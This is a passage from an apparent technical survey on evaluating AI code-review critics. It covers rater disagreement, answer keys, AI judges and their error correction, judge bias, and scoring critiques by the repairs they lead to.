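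The CriticGPT results don't show exactly how much the written description helped. The programs with reference bugs also contained different errors from those in the ordinary low-rated answers, and more obvious differences between critiques could have raised agreement by themselves. A cleaner test would have two groups of raters judge the same critiques of the same programs, with only one group given the description.

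Critique-bug inclusion ignores every real error except the one described to raters, and reading that description may also influence their other ratings. In the earlier `top_scores` example, a rater who has read about the wrong order might call a critique comprehensive because it reports that bug, without noticing the error when n is 0. Two raters who both made this mistake would agree perfectly even though their ratings were wrong.

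Disagreement between raters may also explain why critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors rated unmodified programs inconsistently, which produced a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic. A reward model can learn little when contractors prefer different critiques for no consistent reason.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Many unmodified programs contain no severe error, so they also provide fewer examples of correctly identified errors to learn from. Collecting several ratings of each critique of an unmodified program and training on the majority view would help separate the two explanations. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers did not report a human evaluation of these critics.

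### Claims that a rater cannot check

An example from McAleese and colleagues shows how hard it can be to check an obscure claim. Someone had written two Python functions to encrypt and decrypt a message, and CriticGPT made two specific complaints:

- The program imported the encryption library under the name `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, and so risked a clash with an older, insecure library.
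- The program discarded the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the encrypted message.

The researchers note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. The second complaint is correct. The first is partly true, because the two libraries can clash if someone installs both. However, `Crypto` is the package's normal name, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version. A rater who knows Python but not this library would have to look that up or guess.

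On the CriticGPT form, a rater who can't tell whether a claimed bug is real can choose 4 for hallucinated bugs. When the evaluator compares scores, that critique ranks below one scored 1 and above one scored 7, whether or not the bug is real. A trusting rater might choose 1 instead and leave an invented bug unpenalised, while a suspicious one might choose 7 and penalise a correct comment. Penalising correct comments would be a particular problem because a critic is most useful when it finds errors that people would miss on their own.

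An obscure claim in a critique causes little difficulty when raters judge critique-bug inclusion, because they can ignore it and look for the reference bug. They do have to assess the claim when they rate hallucinated bugs and overall quality.

One solution is to let raters leave a claim undecided. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), which looks for mismatches between software and its documentation, let reviewers mark a finding as genuine, a false positive or impossible to determine.

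*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) goes further and requires the critic to provide evidence. In its benchmark, models criticise each other's answers to mathematical questions. Each critique must include a witness, something a person can check without understanding the whole answer, such as a counterexample or a specific step that does not follow. For the encryption program, a suitable witness would be an altered message that the program decrypts without reporting a problem.

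A panel of models first voted on each critique, and people decided cases where the panel was not unanimous. These people had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tools and skip questions outside their expertise. If one had low confidence in a judgement, a second person reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. If people still could not resolve a claim, the researchers left that case out of the results. The process took about 90 hours of human work.

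Leaving out comments that raters cannot resolve avoids forcing them to guess, but it can make a critic's score look more certain than it is. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments, of which raters confirm 60, reject 20 and cannot resolve 20. Its precision is 75% on the resolved comments, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 80% on all 100. Reporting the number of unresolved comments lets readers work out this range.

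## Answer keys and AI judges

Checking critiques by hand is slow, and every new critic writes new comments to check, so many recent benchmarks automate the work. The evaluator prepares an answer key, which lists the accepted findings for each piece of code, and a language model, the AI judge, decides which of the critic's comments match a finding on the list. Scoring another critic then takes only computing time.

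### How a judge matches comments to a key

Suppose the answer key for the earlier `top_scores` program has one entry: "The function returns the highest scores in ascending order instead of descending." A critic writes, "`sorted` puts the smallest value first, so callers get 80, 90 rather than 90, 80." The comment describes the same error in almost entirely different words.

Older benchmarks compared the comment's wording with the key's, using measures such as BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that two texts share. *CR-Bench-v2* criticises these measures for rewarding similarity to the reference instead of detection of the defect. In this example, they would give the correct comment a low score. A comment that swapped "ascending" and "descending" in the key's sentence would score much higher, even though it describes the error backwards.

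AI judges can compare meaning instead. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, has a benchmark called ReviewBench that counts an issue as found when the critic identifies the same underlying problem in the same code path, whatever words it uses. GitHub has a separate benchmark with the same name.

Some evaluators use a judge only for doubtful cases. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a procedure with two passes:

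1. A program checks whether a comment and an entry in the key refer to the same file, whether their line numbers are within five lines of each other, and whether they describe compatible types of problem. If all three agree, the comment counts as correct. If the key has no entry for that file, the comment counts as a false alarm.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 examines the remaining comments, which concern the right file but the wrong lines or type. It can accept a comment, reject it or call it a partial match, which earns half a point.

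The first pass settles about 70% of cases without calling a model, but it can't tell apart two bugs that are close together. In `top_scores`, the error when n is 0 is within five lines of the sorting error, and both are logic bugs, so a comment about the first would count as catching the second. The program could also reject a correct comment if the critic attached it to another file that calls the function.

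### Human review comments as the key

Kumar's SWE-PRBench, released in March 2026, takes its answer key from comments people wrote while reviewing real pull requests. Kumar began with about 3,000 merged pull requests and kept those with at least two substantive human comments, among other conditions. He also excluded any in which AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. He then selected 350 of the remaining 700 using a score that favours features such as longer discussions.

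The judge, GPT-5.2, gives each of a critic's comments one of three labels. If a human reviewer of `top_scores` had mentioned only the wrong order, the labels would work like this:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A person raised the same issue | The scores come out in the wrong order |
| Plausible | The comment is correct, but nobody raised the issue | The function returns the whole list when n is 0 |
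| Fabricated | The comment is false or refers to code that the critic was not shown | The function crashes when n is larger than the number of scores |

A further step pairs each confirmed comment with a single human comment, so that a critic can't earn credit twice by repeating itself.

Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests. When given only the changed lines, a summary and basic information about the pull request, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%. The share of comments that were fabricated, averaged across the different amounts of context, ranged from 19% to 42% depending on the model. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, so the results are for an earlier generation.

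Kumar did not test any human reviewers, but suggests from earlier research that a second person reviewing the same code might find 50% to 70% of the issues in the answer key. The models' 31% is better compared with that range than with 100%. The key includes substantive comments of any kind, whereas Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench keeps only bugs, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

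The paper is inconsistent about how hard the pull requests are. Kumar classifies them by where a reviewer would find the evidence of a problem:

| Location of the evidence | Share given in the text | Share given in the table | Share of the 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | 34% | 66% (232) | 40% |
| Elsewhere in the same file | 40% | 21% (75) | 40% |
| In other files | 26% | 12% (43) | 20% |

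The table is probably right, because its counts add up to 350 and match a separate breakdown by programming language. The tested sample therefore probably contains a larger share of harder cases than the full set. This has little effect on the results for the three models whose scores Kumar reports by type. Weighting those scores to match the full set's mix of types changes each model's overall score by at most about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

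Kumar also gave the models more context, such as surrounding code and outlines of the tests, and all eight scored lower overall than without it. Kumar thinks the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines. An incomplete key could produce a similar drop if the extra context helped models find real problems that nobody had mentioned. But Kumar also reports that the models fabricated more comments when given the most context, which gaps in the key would not explain.

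### Comments that match nothing in the key

Human reviewers do not record every problem, so a comment that matches nothing in the key may be a false alarm or a real problem they missed. Kumar's "plausible" label avoids treating these missed problems as false alarms, but they can still lower a critic's score slightly. The scoring formula rewards a high share of confirmed comments and applies a small penalty when the share of plausible comments exceeds 70%.

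An answer key written by experts can still be incomplete. For one set of 50 pull requests in *CodeReviewBench*, experts listed 136 issues. Each time people reviewed the same pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. The key was also missing 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three review tools. Several tools can make the same mistake, so some of these concerns may be false alarms. If all 41 were real, the key would contain only 77% of the combined total.

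Bugs missing from the answer key can also change which critic ranks first. Suppose some code contains 200 bugs and the key lists only 100 of them. Critic A finds 60 of the listed bugs and 20 of the unlisted ones, while critic B finds 50 of each. B finds 100 bugs in total and A only 80, but A scores 60% against the key and B scores 50%.

People can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of the unmatched comments. If a critic makes 100 comments and 30 match the key, its apparent precision is 30%. Suppose people then check 20 of the other 70 and find that 12 are correct. That suggests about 42 of the 70 are correct, which raises the estimated precision to 72%. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, but it is much more informative than assuming that all 70 are wrong. Another improvement, which Khan and colleagues recommend in their survey, is to assess critiques against several reference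 answers instead of one.

*CodeReviewBench* also has a much larger part that needs no expert answer key. For about 500,000 pull requests, GPT-5 Nano lists the suggestions a review tool made, lists the issues developers addressed afterwards, and matches the two lists. Precision is the share of the tool's suggestions that developers acted on. Recall is the share of addressed issues that the tool had raised.

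Developers' actions don't always show whether a comment was right. Someone may correct a misspelled name at once but put off fixing a serious design flaw. In more than half of the pull requests, nobody did anything after the tool's review, perhaps because its comments were useless or because nobody read them. The benchmark excludes such cases, and its standard filters keep only 41% of the data.

The researchers compared how the two parts of their benchmark ranked 11 tools. Rankings by precision were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few tools, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.94. Rankings by F1, which also depends on recall, did not agree. This is unsurprising, because the two parts define a missed issue differently. If a tool overlooks a problem that the experts listed but the developer never fixed, it counts as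 a miss only under the experts' key.

Product updates provide stronger evidence. The researchers looked for sudden changes in the tools' daily scores and found eight, five of which coincided with changes that vendors had announced. For five of the eight, they also had scores on the expert key before and after the change, and both methods agreed on the direction every time. Developers' actions may therefore be useful for noticing when a tool has changed, even if they don't accurately measure how many bugs it misses.

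### Keys that the tested system helped to write

The list of developers' actions can also inflate recall, because the tool being tested influences what goes on the list. A developer may have fixed a problem only because the tool pointed it out. If a tool reports two small problems and the developer fixes only those, the tool's recall is 100%, however many serious bugs remain.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator combines findings from several sources to make a more complete key. GitHub announced its ReviewBench in October 2026, and Zhou and Carderera de Diego describe it as having "multi-source ground truth". 송 reports that GitHub has used it to compare possible designs for its own Copilot reviewer. Any Copilot findings in the key would give Copilot an advantage over reviewers that contributed none.

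The advantage can be large. Suppose that a set of pull requests contains 200 real bugs. Reviewers A and B each find 100, and experts find 60. Half of the experts' bugs are among A's and half are among B's, as we would expect if all three found bugs at random. The reviewers' recall depends on who contributed to the key:

| Sources of the key | Entries | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and A | 130 | 100 of 130 (77%) | 65 of 130 (50%) |
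| Experts only | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Experts and B | 130 | 65 of 130 (50%) | 100 of 130 (77%) |

A and B are equally good, but A appears to be 27 percentage points better because its findings contributed to the key. If the evaluator runs A again for the test, the advantage will be smaller because A won't repeat all its earlier findings. If A finds 80% of the bugs it found before and 20% of the others, it gets 86 of 130, or 66%, which is still 16 points more than B.

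Having people verify every entry does not solve this, because it removes false findings from the key but doesn't add the real bugs that only B would have found. A high rate of correct entries is therefore no evidence that the key is fair to both reviewers.

The evaluator could leave out the bugs that only A contributed. If the other entries come from experts, this makes the comparison fair, as the middle row of the table shows. If B contributed too, removing only A's bugs reverses the bias, as the bottom row shows. The evaluator would then also have to remove the bugs that only B contributed, or score each reviewer on a key made without its help.

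This method leaves out the bugs that only one reviewer can find, which are the best evidence that the reviewer adds something. A better solution, though it takes more work, is to run every reviewer on the code, have people check all the findings, and include every correct one. Even then, a reviewer that joins the benchmark later will be at a disadvantage until someone checks its new findings.

An AI model can also influence an answer key without being a reviewer whose findings go into it. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Claude Opus 4.5 decided which bugs a reviewer could reasonably detect and wrote the reference comments. The researchers avoided the most direct conflict by not using Opus 4.5 as a reviewer or judge, but they did use the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. They warn that Opus 4.5's filtering may have removed bugs that a person could have caught.

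The people who write an answer key can have an interest in what it contains. Two of the researchers behind *CodeReviewBench* work for Greptile and Augment, which make code review tools, and the paper's expert key extends earlier lists from people at those companies. A company may tend to choose the sorts of bugs its product was designed to find, although these ties don't put the tools' own findings into the key.

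### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

Even with a perfect key, the judge may match comments incorrectly. Two numbers describe how often this happens:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct comments that the judge accepts.
- Specificity is the share of wrong comments that the judge rejects.

A judge that accepts every comment has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. If the judge only matches comments to the answer key, a "correct" comment is one that actually matches an entry in the key.

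Many evaluators report only how often the judge agrees with people, which combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decides whether reported security flaws match known ones. Two doctoral students in security independently checked 50 reports and agreed with each other on all of them. The judge agreed with them on 48 (96%) and rejected a true match in the other two.

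The judge's sensitivity depends on how many of the 50 reports were true matches. It was 95% if 40 were, since the judge would have accepted 38, but 80% if only 10 were, since it would have accepted 8. The evidence on specificity is better because the researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the whole study and found only one mistake. The judge was evidently strict, so its errors would mostly have made the tested systems look slightly worse than they were.

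Kumar checked SWE-PRBench's judge on 30 comments, ten from each of the three labels. A blind second labelling using the same written criteria agreed on 25 of them, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.75. With so few comments, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected comments also hides how many correct comments the judge rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 100 comments and rejects 900, and each kind of verdict is right 90% of the time. Then 90 of the accepted comments are correct, but the judge has also wrongly rejected 90 correct comments. It has accepted only half of the correct comments, although a check of ten accepted and ten rejected comments would suggest that it is 90% accurate.

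Kumar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label 127 comments from ten pull requests. Its labels matched GPT-5.2's on 78.7% of them (kappa 0.616). Both judges gave lower scores to reviews written with more context, which supports that finding. Their agreement is weaker evidence that either judge is accurate, because they may make the same mistakes.

*CodeReviewBench* and *CR-Bench-v2* compared their judges with experts. In *CodeReviewBench*, experts agreed with the judge on 85.6% of 125 matching decisions (kappa 0.71). They worked from a list of developers' actions that the judge had prepared, so the check would not reveal any actions missing from the list. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the judge's label matched the label most experts chose for 71.7% of 60 comments. These experts often disagreed with each other, so the judge's exact accuracy is unknown.

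*CR-Bench-v2* also shows how much scores depend on the choice of judge. Three judges scored the same comments from nine review systems. GPT-5.4 gave every system its highest rate of useful comments, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave every system its lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strictest about known bugs for eight of the nine systems.

The researchers conclude that comparisons made by a single judge are more reliable than absolute scores. For example, all three judges found that each of four models caught more known bugs when it criticised and revised its own review. But the judges did not agree on how much this helped. The table gives the increase in percentage points for each model that wrote reviews:

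| Judge | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

The measured benefit of revision was only slightly larger for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-5.2 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, but more than four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge. The comments were identical, so the difference must come from the judges.

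### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a simple formula can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the one Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The formula works for any yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a comment is correct.

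The comments that a judge accepts are a mixture of correct ones that it rightly accepts and wrong ones that it fails to reject:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose two critics each make 1,000 comments and the judge accepts 550 from each, so both score 55%. The judge accepts 90% of the valid comments from either critic (a sensitivity of 0.9). It rejects 80% of critic A's false alarms but only 70% of critic B's (specificities of 0.8 and 0.7), perhaps because B's sound more convincing.

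| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 55% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Calculation | 0.35 ÷ 0.7 | 0.25 ÷ 0.6 |
| True rate | 50% | 42% |

The judge accepts 450 of A's 500 correct comments and 100 of its 500 wrong ones, for a total of 550. It also accepts 550 of B's comments, made up of 375 of about 417 correct ones and 175 of about 583 wrong ones. The scores are the same, but more of B's score comes from wrong comments that the judge accepted.

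An uncorrected score can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity). With the figures for critic A, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 67%. The judge overrates critics below this level and underrates critics above it, so good and bad critics look more alike than they are. If the judge's error rates are the same for two critics, a true difference of ten percentage points between them appears as seven.

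The correction is useless if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then accepts correct and wrong comments equally often. The correction can also give impossible rates, below zero or above 100%. If the judge accepted only 15% of a critic's comments and its specificity was 0.8, the formula would give a true rate of about −7%. At that specificity, the judge should accept 20% of the comments even from a critic that is always wrong, so either the specificity estimate is too low or chance has affected the score. Lee and colleagues replace values below zero with zero and values above 100% with 100%.

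### How many human labels the correction needs

In practice, nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. An evaluator has to estimate them from comments that people have labelled as correct or wrong, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] ÷ (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

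Here p is the observed rate among n judged comments and t is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity is s₀, estimated from m₀ comments that people labelled wrong, and its sensitivity is s₁, estimated from m₁ comments that people labelled correct. The approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For critic A, suppose that people label 100 correct comments and 100 wrong ones to estimate the judge's error rates. The table compares the resulting interval with three alternatives:

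| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 1,000 comments, uncorrected | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| The same verdicts, corrected using the 200 human labels | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| 200 human labels of randomly chosen comments, no judge | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| 200 human labels, adjusted using the judge's verdicts | 50% | 45% to 55% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate of 50%. It accounts for the limited number of comments but not for the judge's errors. Judging more comments would make the interval narrower without bringing it closer to the true rate.

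The correction removes the bias, but in this example it is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. It would be more precise with a more accurate judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the corrected interval would run from about 45% to 55%. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison and find that a corrected judge is better only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate.

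The last row uses a method called PPI++. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains, it starts from the human labels and uses the judge to correct for an unusual sample:

Estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all comments − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find that 52% of the 200 sampled comments are correct. The judge accepts 58% of that sample but 55% of all the critic's comments, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 52% − 0.6 × 3%, or about 50%. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge has little influence.

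Lee and colleagues also suggest dividing the human labels unevenly between correct and wrong comments. An evaluator can begin with ten of each, see whether the judge's error rate on correct comments or on wrong ones contributes more uncertainty, and collect more labels of that kind. In one of their examples, about 200 labels divided evenly were enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

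Comparing two critics takes more labels than scoring one. With 200 labels for each critic, the eight-point difference between A and B has a 95% interval from about −5 to 22 points. The evaluator would know that the two 55% scores were misleading but could not yet be confident that A was better.

### When the judge's accuracy depends on the critic

An evaluator could save money by measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every critic. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if a new critic makes more or fewer errors than the one used for the measurement. This requires the judge to be equally likely to accept a correct comment from either critic, and equally likely to reject a wrong one. Fiedler examines what happens when these rates differ between critics.

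In the example above, correcting both critics' scores with the judge's error rates on A would give both an estimated true rate of 50% and hide B's disadvantage. Now suppose the judge is even worse at spotting B's false alarms, with a specificity of 0.65, while B's true rate is still 42%. B's observed rate rises to 58%, and the same correction lowers it only to 54%. B then appears to lead by three points before the correction and by four after it, although A is eight points better.

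The correction makes the false lead larger because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0.7 for critic A. If it were 0.3, the false lead would be more than twice as large. Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was really five percentage points better than another. When the judge's J was 0.3 for the worse model and 0.6 for the better one, applying the same correction to both gave a more biased result than using the uncorrected scores.

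Fiedler found differences of this size in real data as well. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows J for each combination:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
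| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large was barely better than guessing at marking Gemma 3's biology answers, and the confidence interval for its J includes zero. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for the models gave an apparently confident result in the wrong direction.

These were test answers, and a judge that matches code review comments to a key has an easier task than one that must work out the right answer, so the size of the differences may not be the same for critics. The danger still applies, because critics also differ in how clearly they write and how plausible their mistakes are.

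Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same error rates for both models. If it includes zero, the difference may still be large enough to matter, especially when the two models have similar scores. Checking this requires human labels for both models' outputs, so sharing error rates reduces labeling much less than expected. An evaluator who has established that a judge's error rates are similar for two models can reuse those rates in later tests of the same models.

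### Judges from the critic's own model family

A judge may treat critics differently because it is related to one of them. Farrag mentions self-enhancement bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, among the biases that earlier research examined, along with favouring longer answers and favouring an answer because of its position in a list. In the correction's terms, a judge that favours its own family has a higher sensitivity or a lower specificity for comments from related critics.

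A high score from a related judge does not prove favouritism, because the judge may be lenient with everyone. Consider two critics and two judges from companies X and Y:

| | Judge from X | Judge from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Critic from X | 70% | 58% |
| Critic from Y | 60% | 56% |

The judge from X scores the critic from X 12 points higher than the judge from Y does, and the critic from Y 4 points higher. The eight-point difference between these gaps may arise because the judge from X favours the critic from X, or because the judge from Y favours the critic from Y. It is also possible that neither judge is biased, and the judge from X is better at recognising correct but oddly worded comments from the critic from X. To find out, people would have to label comments from both critics and measure each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

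In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.4 rated a higher share of comments as useful than any other judge did for all nine systems, including those that used Google's models, so it was lenient in general. It could still have given OpenAI's models an extra advantage.

Kumar accepts that his judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, may have favoured other OpenAI models. Any such bias wasn't enough to put them on top, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked fifth and sixth of the eight models. His test with a second judge used only comments by GPT-4o-mini, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models more generously than other companies' models.

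In Fiedler's biology results, the judge Gemma 4 was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma 3, a model from the same family. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model, had the same difficulty, so something about Gemma 3's answers is a likelier explanation than the family relationship.

Using judges from several companies makes it easier to notice favouritism towards one model family. For *CodeReviewBench*, judges from three families repeated the matching for a sample of 180 pull requests and agreed closely. But comparing AI judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. Farrag cites earlier research in which AI judges underestimated how often human-written Java and Python code was correct. If AI judges also underrate comments written by people, a comparison between critics and human reviewers would favour the critics whichever AI judge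 the evaluator chose.

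## Scoring a critique by the repair it leads to

An evaluator can also score a critique by giving it to a reviser, usually a language model that edits the answer, and then testing the edited version. If the error is gone, the critique counts as useful. This method doesn't need a person or an AI judge to decide whether the critique is right.

The earlier `top_scores` function returned the right scores in the wrong order, so it fails a test that checks that the scores 70, 90 and 80 with n = 2 give 90, 80. If a critic reports the wrong order, the reviser can reverse it, and the program passes. If the critic only asks for a written description of the function, the reviser adds one and the program still fails. The critic's wording doesn't matter as long as the reviser understands it.

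### What the score assumes

Scoring a critique by the repair it leads to relies on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the reviser can fix the error the critique describes, the reviser would not have fixed it without the critique, and the test passes if and only if the error is gone.

A weak reviser can spoil an answer despite a sound critique. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, had models of different sizes write answers, criticise them and revise them. They examined 50 cases in which a reviser with 0.6 billion parameters made an answer worse, while one with 32 billion did better with the same critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the small reviser had changed parts of the answer that were already correct. An evaluator who scored the critiques using only this reviser would have blamed the critic.

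A strong reviser may find the error without help. To write a description of `top_scores`, it has to work out what the function does, and it might notice the wrong order. The critic would then get credit for a bug it never mentioned.

The test may also reject a good repair. Suppose it searches the program's text for `reverse=True`, a common way to sort from highest to lowest in Python. A reviser could instead use `heapq.nlargest(n, scores)`, which returns the n highest scores in the right order. This also fixes the other bug, which appears when n is 0, but it fails the test.

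Repair scores depend heavily on the reviser, so they are comparable only when the critics share a reviser. In one task, Yang, Harris and colleagues had models make programs faster without breaking them. With Qwen3 models, the success rate varied by 4 percentage points across critic sizes and by 50 across reviser sizes. With Gemma 3 models, it varied by 5 and 17 points, respectively.

Even when critics share a reviser, the score can hide real differences between them. In one example from the same study, a plan for a day of meetings gave one person too little time and scheduled another before she was available. The large critic caught both mistakes, while the small one caught only the first. The larger critic's extra findings often made little difference to the final answers, apparently because the reviser did not always use them. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable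 Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an AI judge rated larger critics' critiques of writing tasks more highly, but with the same reviser, those critiques led on average to hardly any more improvement.

### Turning human review comments into tests

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, apply the method to real pull requests. They built their benchmark, c-CRAB, from comments that people had written while reviewing code:

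1. GPT-5.2 discarded comments that did not describe a specific problem that could be checked, such as questions and praise. The researchers had refined its instructions using 100 comments that they labelled by hand.
2. The researchers set up a working copy of each project so that tests could run.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code under review and pass on the code after the problem had been fixed. If it didn't, GPT-5.2 could use the error messages to try again, with up to three attempts in total.
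4. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised the code using the human comment but without seeing the test. The researchers kept the comment only if the revised code passed.

Most of the comments did not survive this process:

| Stage | Pull requests | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 671 | 1,313 |
| After removing comments that a test could not check | 410 | 595 |
| After writing tests | 339 | 481 |
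| After checking that the reviser could pass them | 184 | 234 |

One surviving comment concerns a function that checks keyboard layouts for a chat program. The human reviewer pointed out that `[1]` would crash it, so the test checks that this input returns `False`. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported the same problem in quite different words, and the revised code passed the test. The two comments had a similarity of zero on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences.

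Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial reviewers and the open-source PR-Agent. The same version of Claude Code that had checked the tests revised the code for all four:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (42) | Passed, tests that inspect the code (192) | Passed, all tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
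| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four reviewers led to a pass on 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%).

Claude Code's lead over Codex and PR-Agent comes entirely from the tests that inspect the code. On the tests that run the code, all three passed 16 of 42. Devin passed 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code also made the revisions, which may have given it an advantage because it might follow comments in its own style more reliably.

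Claude Code also wrote about four times as many comments as Codex, with about 18 comments per test passed compared with about 7 for Codex. False alarms hardly lower the pass rate, because they matter only if acting on them makes one of these tests fail. A reviewer can therefore raise its score by commenting more. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains a critic for web pages, found that pages revised after the critic's longest critiques scored 54.0 on average, compared with 38.5 after its shortest. However, the researchers did not control critique length, so pages that were easier to improve might also have received longer critiques.

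### Why human reviewers score 100%

Zhang and colleagues give human reviewers a score of 100%, but this follows from how they built the benchmark. They wrote the tests from the human comments, then removed every test that the reviser could not pass with the human comment as guidance. Human comments had led to a pass on only 234 of the original 481 tests, or 49%. AI comments might have led to a pass on some of the other 247, but the benchmark excludes those tests.

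The filter is sensible because if the reviser fails a test even with the original human comment, its failure with an AI reviewer's comment is weak evidence about the quality of that comment. But the filter also selects problems that people described in a way this particular reviser could use. A second human reviewer who checked the same code without seeing the first one's comments would not score 100%, because people notice different things.

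An AI reviewer can score low and still make useful comments. Two annotators examined 92 comments by the four tools on six pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful. They counted any valid problem or suggested improvement as useful, so some of these may have been nitpicks. The tools commented more often than people on unusual inputs and testing, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. In one project, for example, a human reviewer asked for a different way of detecting the Colab programming environment, to match the rest of the code, which a tool has little reason to suggest if it doesn't know the project's habits.

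### Tests that accept only one repair

Zhang and colleagues call 192 of the 234 tests (82%) structural, meaning that they inspect the program's text or interface instead of running it to see what it does. This suits comments about naming or consistency, but it can make a test pass only for one particular repair.

In one pull request, a programmer added a database field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer recommended `TextField`, which has no such limit, because "Somebody might want to put three 60-character-long columns here". Claude Code also reported that the limit could cause trouble, but it suggested either raising the limit to 400 characters, to match a similar field elsewhere in the code, or documenting it. The test required the word `TextField`, so the code revised with Claude Code's comment failed.

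Zhang and colleagues regard this as a strength of their method. An AI judge had treated the two comments as equivalent, but in their view only `TextField` solves the underlying problem. Their position is reasonable if the aim is to measure agreement with the human reviewer, but less convincing as a measure of whether Claude Code found the error. In Django, which this project uses, the limit in the line shown applies to each name separately, so three names of 60 characters would have fitted. Claude Code's warning about a single very long name therefore described the problem more accurately than the human reviewer's comment, which the method used as the right answer.

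It is unclear how many tests are too narrow. Two of the researchers independently checked whether 50 of the tests captured the human comments, and they agreed 84% of the time. They attributed their disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely. The paper cites the 84% agreement as a sign that the tests are generally sound, but that figure doesn't show how many tests the two researchers approved.

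### The reviser without a critique

To find out how much a critique contributes, an evaluator has to know what the same reviser would do without it:

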